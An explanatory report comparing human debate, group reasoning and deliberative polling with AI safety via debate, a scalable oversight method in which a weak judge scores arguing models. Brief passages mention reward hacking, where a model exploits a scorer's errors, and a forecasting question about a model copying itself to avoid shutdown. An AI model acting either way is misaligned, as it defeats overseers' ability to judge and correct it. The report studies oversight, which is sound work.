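# Debate between humans and debate between AI models as ways to resolve hard questions

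## What is being compared?

People have long used structured argument to settle questions they can't look up. Juries hear two advocates before reaching a verdict, debating societies vote after the speeches, and scientists who disagree publish replies to one another. Since 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, have worked on a version for AI models. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge with less knowledge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. If this works, people could use it to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Human experience is relevant to whether it will work, but not in an obvious way, because people who argue about hard questions often fail to agree, whereas model debate doesn't require agreement.

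In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked 22 people whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. Eleven of the participants were specialists worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. For eight weeks they read, forecast and talked on video calls, looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's view of the main question. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities)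 or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The project produced a list of cruxes to watch, but the two groups' median estimates were still far apart at the end, at 20% for the worried specialists and 0.12% for the sceptics.

A researcher running a model debate on the same question would give one copy of a model the answer "yes" and another copy the answer "no", let them argue for a few rounds, and ask a judge to choose. Nobody would ask the debaters what they believed. The judge would pick an answer, and until 2100 nobody could confirm a "no". (If the right answer is "yes", there may be nobody left to mark it.)

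### The human formats

In a judged debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and someone else decides who won. At public events, the audience often decides by voting before and after the debate. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, used this method in June 2023 to judge a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to the blog Global Nerdy, a clear majority still backed the motion at the end, but the side against it won because it had gained 4% of the vote. The winner was chosen by the change in audience opinion, which does not show which side was right.

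Deliberative polling has no winner. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. The organisers poll a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and put their questions to competing experts and politicians. Then the organisers ask the original poll questions again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* interprets the changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. Those conclusions might still be incorrect. The method also suits questions of policy better than questions of fact, such as the odds of catastrophe by 2100. For the Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals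 in Colorado's consumer AI law for regulating algorithms that make decisions about people.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together what would test their disagreement, then carry out the test or inquiry together. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman offered this as a replacement for the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which each side attacks the other's weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes anything. Under the protocol that Kahneman and a rival published, a mediator keeps the records, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment once the results are in. The 2023 project on AI risk was a collaboration of this kind, except that its participants had no experiment to run and used cruxes instead.

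### The model format

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game that most later work adapts:

1. Two models see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

One model's gain is the other's loss. In this original version, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters since then have mostly assigned opposite answers, so one debater has to defend a false one. In a recent example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and told each debater to keep to 100 words a turn, for three turns. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither had the advantage of seeing the other's turn first. The judges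 were either people without expertise in the topic or less capable models.

The debaters need some advantage over the judge, or the judge might as well answer alone. In 2018 models were worse than people at most things, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, which would give them an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. With today's models an experimenter can also choose a weaker judge, as Carro and colleagues did.

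Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, normally for as many rounds as the debate would last. The experimenter assigns the model the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) treat this as a worst case of current training practice, one in which human raters cannot tell correct output from incorrect.

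Consultancy is a weak baseline. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts its answer with probability *p* when that answer is right and *q* when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in ½[*p* + (1 − *q*)] of cases. If the consultant is equally persuasive either way, *p* equals *q* and the judge is correct exactly half the time, however well the judge would have done without help. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore also tested the judge unaided, and tried an "open" consultancy in which the model picks its own answer, which is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. The unaided judge is the most important of these comparisons, because if debate beats consultancy but not the judge working alone, the experiment has shown only that two biased advisers reduce the judge's accuracy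 less than one does.

### Why anyone wants the verdict

The purpose of a jury trial is to reach a verdict, but in AI debate, researchers mostly use the judge's verdict as a score to train the models.

Much of the training of current models uses reinforcement, in which the model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the scorer can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any human reader to find, and a rater's score stops tracking quality. A model can then score well by exploiting the scorer's errors instead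 of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system are called scalable oversight, and model debate is one candidate. In a debate, the opposing model has a strong incentive to find the subtle flaw and show it to the judge. OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018) compared this to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

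A judge's verdicts can be converted directly into training rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one role solve a mathematics problem and the other criticise the solution, then sampled a weaker judge model eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, not in the debate training. A judge is unnecessary when there is an answer key, so the method is intended for tasks without one. Their examples include summarising very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge gives better rewards after a debate than after a consultancy or after reading the answer alone. Irving and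 colleagues note that once training is over, one can skip the debate and stop as soon as the model has stated its answer.

This purpose also explains why the format is so combative. After Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a listener objected that people seeking the truth usually rely on something more like peer review, where authors defend what they believe. Bowman replied that we can be fairly confident that a person who wants to argue for a claim believes it, but that we should not assume this of language models, whose motives may be alien. The judge's situation is therefore closer to that of a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect and adversarial evidence is normal.

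### Three outcomes that come apart

"Did the debate work?" can mean at least three things. Convergence means that the disputants' beliefs move closer together. Audience opinion change is the difference between what listeners think before and after the debate. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

Suppose a sealed jar holds 430 beans, and Ana and Ben disagree about whether it holds more than 500. Ana puts the probability at 90% and Ben puts it at 10%, while a hundred listeners are evenly split.

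- Ben comes round to Ana's 90%. The listeners stay where they were and the judge sides with Ana. The disputants have converged completely, on the wrong answer.
- Ana and Ben do not budge, but Ana is funnier, and 20 listeners switch to her side. So does the judge. Opinion has changed and nothing else has improved.
- Ana and Ben do not budge and the vote stays at 50 to 50. The judge, however, follows Ben's measurement of the jar and gets the answer right.

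The last case is the most relevant to the prospects of model debate, because it means that two debaters who never agree can still be useful to a third party. Convergence hardly applies to model debaters when a researcher has assigned their sides, since a debater that came round to the opposing answer would be debating badly.

The outcomes also differ in what it takes to measure them. A questionnaire before and after the event is enough to measure convergence or audience change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median listener at a Harvard book talk moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, a result that didn't require knowing whether the move was towards the truth. Measuring judge accuracy does require knowing the correct answer. Even then, a correct verdict may not be a result of the debate, because the judge may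 have held the right view all along. To address this, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior belief (the answer and confidence the judge gave before reading any arguments) and arranged for about half the judges to start out wrong.

### Three kinds of question

How much a debate can help a judge depends heavily on the kind of question being debated. This report groups studies by three kinds of question, because success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another.

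In a *hidden-evidence question*, the debaters can see evidence that would settle the question, but the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues built a game in which both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge sees nothing, but each debater may reveal one pixel and cannot fake it. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The game depends on the judge being able to trust that pixel. Irving and colleagues observe that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

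A *checkable-reasoning question* depends on steps that a judge can verify once somebody points them out. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and Bob picks the half where her count is too high. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until Alice has to defend a particular number, say 91, as prime. The judge can then show that she is wrong by multiplying 7 by 13, without having to count the primes.

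An *evidence-poor question* is one that neither the available evidence nor a checkable chain of reasoning can settle. The usual example is whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100. Unlike the debaters in the coin case, who know how the coin landed, debaters on this question don't know the answer, so they rely on analogies and on their judgement about which analogy to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both observations are reasonable, and neither group can point to a checkable fact that decides between them.

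Some questions are hard to classify as evidence-poor or not. Carro and colleagues used a question about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concentrated on exploratory research. The answer is on record, so evidence exists. But if a debater can only assert what it remembers and has no document to show, the judge has little more to go on than in the case of the unseen coin.

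### People in the debaters' place

In 2019, language models could not debate well enough for their debates to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell (2019) proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the debaters in the meantime. Many of their questions were about the judge, such as whether an ordinary person can tell which debater is honest, whether some people are better at it, and whether training helps. A psychologist could study these questions without using a machine learning system. Drawing on research on superforecasters, they hoped it might be possible to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

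They acknowledged a problem with the plan. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, but without one an experimenter can't tell whether the debate worked. So they would start with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The false answer should be plausible, the debaters should know more than the judge, a full proof should not fit within the debate, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The question of whether there will be a catastrophe by 2100 doesn't meet the first requirement, because its answer isn't known.

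Using humans as stand-ins for models can distort the results. People give themselves away when they lie, by tone of voice or by the time they take to invent things, and experts may be out of practice at lying. The honest side could then win for reasons that would not carry over to a model. Irving and Askell therefore wanted to know whether honesty is the *winning strategy* against a practised liar, which is much harder to establish than that honest people usually win. Their own informal trials, which they did not offer as data, had mixed results. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater had no idea what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. For the next debate, they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side.

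## When does argument bring people to the right answer?

Results are mixed both in Irving and Askell's informal trials and in the much larger body of research on how people argue. The clearest successes come from logic puzzles. The best-known puzzle is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they have to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

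Most people turn over the E, and many also turn over the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could, because the rule doesn't say what has to be behind an even number.

In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 10% to 20% of people solved the task alone, and 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups (described in Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*). Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, found a smaller gain, from 9% to 50%. When Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to guess how well individuals and groups would do, even specialists underestimated the groups (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

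In the usual pattern, which psychologists call "truth wins", a group adopts the right answer if one member has it and understands why it is right. If 15% of people can solve the task alone, about 56% of five-person groups should then succeed, because that is the chance that a group includes at least one solver (1 − 0.85⁵). If 20% can, 67% of groups should succeed. Moshman and Geil's groups did a bit better than this, so some of them probably worked out the answer even though no member had started with it.

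### Arguments or confidence

An argument for the right answer can persuade people even without signs that the person making it is confident. Trouche and colleagues tested this by giving 42 students in Paris short problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is five cents, though ten is tempting. Each student then read another student's argument on a printed sheet, with no tone of voice or words like "obviously" to convey confidence. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer did not switch in any of 35 cases.

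One of the follow-up experiments was close to a very short judged debate. Participants read that Paul is looking at Linda, Linda is looking at Patrick, Paul is married and Patrick is not. They had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Everyone read one argument for "yes" and one for "cannot be determined". Of the 55 people in the analysis, five were right at the start and stayed right, and 21 of the other 50 switched to the right answer, which raised accuracy from 9% to 47%. The people who had been surest of the wrong answer were no less likely to switch than the rest.

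When the researchers altered the question so that the argument for "yes" no longer worked, only one reader in 26 was persuaded by it. So the readers were mostly following the logic, not the phrasing. Still, more than half of those who were wrong at first were still wrong after seeing a two-line proof.

Face-to-face discussion did better. In Neuchâtel, 22% of students solved the Linda puzzle alone, and 63% gave the right answer after talking in groups of three to five. Eleven of the groups had a member who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer, even though someone else was the most confident in four of them. (Trouche and colleagues excluded one more group with a solver, which decided that widowers might be neither married nor unmarried.) The talking itself seems to matter. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*,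 found that a counter-intuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Confident people sometimes persuade others to accept a wrong answer, even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Trouche and colleagues also gave three arithmetic problems to groups of French ten-year-olds. On two of them, groups that included a child who had solved the problem nearly always got it right. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of 13 such groups did, and confident children often talked the others into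 the wrong answer. The solvers' written reasons were sound, so they most likely found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

### Demonstrable answers

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent much of his career on the question of when truth wins. He and Ellis proposed in 1986 that it depends on whether the right answer is "demonstrable", which requires four things:

1. The group agrees on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, in which the problem has an answer.
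2. The group has enough information to find that answer.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they see it worked out.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to work it out for them.

The selection task meets all four conditions. Everyone has the cards and the rule, and anyone can see why a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The stamp problem probably failed the fourth, because a child who won't contradict a classmate won't demonstrate the right answer.

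The third condition explains some odder results. Levin and Druyan found in 1993 that 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed. Trouche and colleagues point out that children who have never encountered that distinction may have sensible reasons for the wrong answer. Stanovich and West gave people arguments on both sides of problems about base rates (how common something is before you look at the particular case). The argument for the textbook answer was no more persuasive than the argument against it, and experts have long disagreed about some of these problems.

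Laughlin's conditions nearly describe a checkable-reasoning question, but they also require someone present who is willing and able to point out the steps. Argument is less likely to bring people to the right answer on evidence-poor questions, because the second condition fails before the discussion starts.

### Many small conversations

On many questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, few people can prove an answer from memory, but most can give some reason for their guess. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, put eight questions of this kind to 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone first had 20 seconds per question to write down an estimate. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterward, everyone answered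 all eight again alone.

Even without discussion, averaging all the first guesses gave 52% less error than the individual guesses. But averaging just four group answers, from 20 people in total, gave 49% less error than averaging the first guesses of 1,400 people. A second chance to think can't explain this, since on questions nobody had discussed, averages of the second answers were less than 3% better than averages of the first.

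Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had only combined their numbers by a rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. They simulated seven such rules, and the real groups beat all of them. When they repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done.

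The groups had to be separate for this to work. One group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together and pushed the groups further apart (psychologists call this group polarization). So agreement within a single group was weak evidence that it was right, and the gain came from averaging groups whose errors differed. Carro and colleagues cite this research to support using panels of three or four judges.

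### What groups leave out

Suppose three jurors are deciding whether a suspect is guilty. There are five pieces of evidence, two incriminating and three exonerating. Every juror knows both incriminating facts, but each knows a different one of the three exonerating facts. Each juror therefore sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, and leans towards guilty. If they shared everything they knew, they would find three reasons to acquit and two to convict. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and the example comes from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*.

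Real groups tend not to share all the information their members have. The usual explanation, described in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, is that people are more likely to mention a fact, and to repeat it afterwards, if everyone already has it. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. Groups that pooled more of their private information tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56.

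The problem extends beyond students choosing between imaginary job candidates. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in children's heart medicine, cites evidence that clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses on cases with hidden profiles than on comparison cases. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave everyone in a group the same preferences and a financial reason to choose well, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

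*Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) reports a more worrying result for anyone designing a debate. Each participant, working alone, first read a misleading subset of the facts about some job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Participants still hardly ever picked the best candidate. As the title suggests, people judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they have already formed. Showing a judge the evidence is therefore necessary but may not be enough, particularly if the judge has had time to form a view. This makes Carro and colleagues' practice of recording each judge's prior belief look sensible.

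Some conflict seems to help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared free discussion with groups where a devil's advocate had to argue against the favoured option. The groups with an advocate made better decisions, but their members got on worse. The paper warns that an advocate may help less when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when groups most need the help.

### Rival advocates

A devil's advocate looks for the facts that everyone else leaves out. A trial does this more thoroughly by giving each side a reason to present whatever facts help its case and leaving the decision to someone else. Economists have worked out when this should succeed.

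A buyer can sometimes learn the truth from a single biased source. Suppose an adviser wants to sell a product and knows how it scored in a test, on a scale from 1 to 10. The adviser can withhold the test report but can't forge it. An adviser with a 10 will show it. A shrewd buyer who sees no report will then assume that the score is 9 or lower, so an adviser with a 9 does better by showing it too, and the same reasoning applies all the way down the scale. A buyer who sees no report therefore concludes that the score is 1, so the buyer learns the score whether or not the adviser shows the report.

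The buyer has to be quite sophisticated for this to work. They need to know that a report exists and which way the adviser is pushing, and a naive buyer who ignores the adviser's silence will overpay. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition can make up for the buyer's naivety if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any report that hurts one adviser helps the other, who will produce it. In the jury example, a defence lawyer who knew all three exonerating facts would have read them out, and the jurors would only have had to count. This is the economic case for preferring debate to consultancy. It relies on nobody being able to fake evidence and on each side having the facts that help it.

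Those conditions are demanding, and often a party has no proof. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure does better, even though Shin assumes that the lone investigator is as well informed as the parties are on average.

In an invented example, a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the claimant will have proof 90% of the time, and if it is false, the defendant will have proof 30% of the time. When neither produces proof, the odds are seven to one that the claim is false, because this happens 70% of the time when the claim is false and 10% of the time when it is true. An arbitrator who rejects the claim in that case is right 95% of the time overall. An investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false,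 learns nothing from an empty search and has to guess, and so is right only 80% of the time. The arbitrator does better by putting the burden of proof on the party more likely to have proof if it is right, which requires knowing which party that is.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) tested people in an adversarial procedure and in an inquisitorial one, where the judge asks the questions. When one side held a damaging fact that the other side knew nothing about, the inquisitorial procedure was better at bringing it out. When the other side had some inkling of the fact, the adversarial procedure was better. This makes sense, because an opponent who knows nothing about a fact doesn't know to ask about it.

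Opposed incentives may also make people reason less well. Mercier argues in a 2016 review that people are better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own, so more disagreement leads to better results. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when group members disagree but have the same incentives, which debaters in a contest do not. Maciejovsky and Budescu nevertheless found that people who competed against each other in auctions learned the selection task as well as people in cooperative groups did. They attributed this partly to feedback about payoffs, which showed bidders when they had gone wrong. That kind of feedback isn't available for a question without a known answer.

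### What an audience vote measures

The Munk debate on AI followed the Oxford style, in which the team that increases its share of the audience's vote wins. This gain roughly measures persuasion, but several things distort it.

The vote shows only net change. A gain of four points could mean that four people in a hundred switched, or that 30 switched one way and 26 the other. A team that starts with 80% of the room can gain at most 20 points, while its opponents can gain 80. If the first ballot has an "undecided" option, both teams can gain at once. People can also help their own side by voting for the other side first and then switching. And the audience chose to buy tickets, so they may not react as other people would.

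None of this would matter much if votes reliably swung towards the truth, and on some kinds of question they may. The 55 people who read both arguments about Linda were in effect an Oxford-style audience. The correct side's share rose from 9% in the first vote to 47% in the second, so it would have won easily on the swing, though it would have lost on a simple majority of the final vote. We know this swing was in the right direction only because we know the answer to the Linda question, and nobody at the Munk debate knew the answer to theirs.

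### The Rootclaim debate

One recent debate had expert judges, a large stake and far more time than an evening event. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with explicit probability calculations. Its method starts with a prior belief, expressed as odds, and multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. For example, Rootclaim halved the odds that Vladimir Putin has cancer, reasoning that about half of cancer patients lose their hair and he hasn't.

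Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID 19 SARS CoV 2* applied the method to the pandemic. It favoured a leak from a Wuhan laboratory over natural spread from animals, and *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* gives the probability as 89%. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on this conclusion against anyone who disagreed. Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the subject as a hobby and was more than 90% sure that the virus had not leaked from a lab, took the bet, although the stake was a large part of his savings. The blogger Scott Alexander described the bet in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). Miller thought a fair judge would pick animal origin with a probability of about 80%, so if the two judges decided independently, there was a 4% chance that both would rule against him.

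The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to weigh all the evidence. In each session, both sides had an hour and a half to present, then took questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics.

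Much of the argument was about facts that someone could look up. Wilf said that a Mr Chen had fallen ill on 8 December 2019 with no connection to the Huanan seafood market, where the first confirmed case worked. Miller answered that Chen had gone into hospital that day about his teeth and caught the virus there a week later. Wilf also cited 92 suspicious cases from before the market outbreak, and Miller replied that investigators had later tested samples from these patients and found no COVID. Alexander thought Miller won most of these exchanges. In closing, Wilf said that Miller knew far more about the subject, but argued that the judges should look at the overall inference instead of counting points.

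On the overall inference, Miller and Wilf couldn't agree on how to reason, let alone on the answer, so Laughlin's first condition failed. For example, Miller argued that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market as a vendor, so a leaked virus had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing in a vendor there. Wilf objected that this is only half of a likelihood ratio, because you also need the chance that the first cluster would be at the market if the virus came from animals. Wilf eventually put that chance below 3%, and thought the chance after a leak was at least 1% because the market was crowded and badly ventilated. On those figures, the market evidence favours animal origin by at most three to one. If an animal outbreak was nearly certain to begin there, as Miller's argument implied, the evidence favours animal origin by nearly 10,000 to one. A judge couldn't find out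 which ratio is closer to the truth by checking a document.

Both judges decided for Miller. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the way the numbers had been presented. Rootclaim had deliberately kept its likelihood ratios moderate to allow for mistakes in its own model. Wilf said Rootclaim could have claimed odds of a million to one that a key feature of the virus's genome did not evolve naturally, but it used 20 to one. If a judge takes both that 20 and Miller's 10,000 at face value, Miller comes out ahead by 500 to one on these two points, partly because Wilf was more modest. That would be a serious fault in any debate where the judge can't check the debaters' probabilities. It may not have decided this debate, since both judges wrote that their calculations were secondary to their general reading of the evidence, which Stansifer set out in 30,000 words.

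One of Miller's slides multiplied about 20 factors to get a probability of around 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ for a lab leak. According to *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Miller later convinced Alexander that this was entirely trolling. But less extreme estimates from the same evidence also differed widely. Alexander compared six calculations, by the two debaters, the two judges, another viewer and Alexander, and they spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's, the range was about seven orders of magnitude, and without Wilf's as well, it was still a factor of 50.

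The debate changed views in its audience. Alexander's probability for an animal origin rose from about 50% to 90%. A prediction market on who would win began at 70% for Wilf's side and shifted towards Miller as the videos came out. Around the same time, a group of superforecasters who had studied the question put the probability of an animal origin at 75%, and listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting.

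We can't yet check whether the judges were right, because the correct answer is still unknown. *Muddy Waters* (2024) describes US intelligence agencies as divided. The National Intelligence Council and several agencies favoured an animal source, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured an incident at a lab. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a lab origin, with low confidence.

Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a lab leak a higher probability than before. Wilf paid and said that the judges had done honest work but got it wrong. He offered to debate Miller again, this time in writing and with more feedback from the judges during the debate, but Miller declined.

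## What does deliberative polling change?

Wilf staked $100,000 and his company's reputation on one answer in the COVID debate. Participants in deliberative polls rarely have a stake like that, and nobody asks them to win or even to agree. If discussion can change minds on contested questions, it ought to do so in a deliberative poll.

A full deliberative poll, with a survey, briefing, discussion and second survey, is a field experiment with several safeguards. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing papers for accuracy and balance. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, where moderators make sure each side's arguments come up without hinting at their own opinions. Participants fill in the final questionnaire in private, and there are no votes or shows of hands beforehand. A control group answers both questionnaires at about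 the same times, without the briefing or discussions. If the control group's answers hardly shift, a change in the news can't explain a shift in the participants' answers.

The comparison with the control group measures the combined effect of the whole event, including the briefing papers, the discussions, the experts and a few days away from home.

### America in One Room

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters formed the control group. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly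 favour) before and after the weekend.

The analysis concentrates on 26 proposals that split the parties badly. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with most of each party leaning the same way as its extreme members. These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
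|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
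| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

Some of these changes were very large for one weekend. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home first fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%, while opinions in the control group barely changed.

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, but seldom because each party moved a similar distance toward the other. On immigration, Republicans moved more than Democrats. On the minimum wage, support fell in both parties, and the gap narrowed because it fell more among Democrats. On the trade agreement, support rose in both parties. Fishkin and colleagues count the changes on 20 of the 26 proposals as significant compared with the control group. They include the trade agreement because Republicans moved to the Democrats' side, although the gap did not shrink significantly.

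The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that did not meet the test for extreme polarization. They had less distance to close on these, but the result still means that the 26 proposals that met the test are a poor guide to what discussion does to opinion in general.

Participants who had started at 0 or 10 also moved towards each other on all 26 proposals, and they moved significantly more than the control group. The comparison matters because somebody at 10 can only go down, so any change in their answer would bring them closer to the other side.

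The two parties also came to dislike each other less. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

### Ten months later

Most of this wore off. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July 2020 it was back up to 4.01. On the economy, where the weekend had moved people to the right, the average rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. A bit less than a third of the immigration shift survived, and about a seventh of the economic one. After accounting for changes in the control group over those ten months, there seems to be no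 lasting effect on policy views. The warmer feelings between the parties faded too. The researchers did not ask the policy questions again after July, so there is no measurement of policy views at one year.

In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points in voting intention among participants (59.5% to 31.3%), but by only four points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the weekend, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth listening to.

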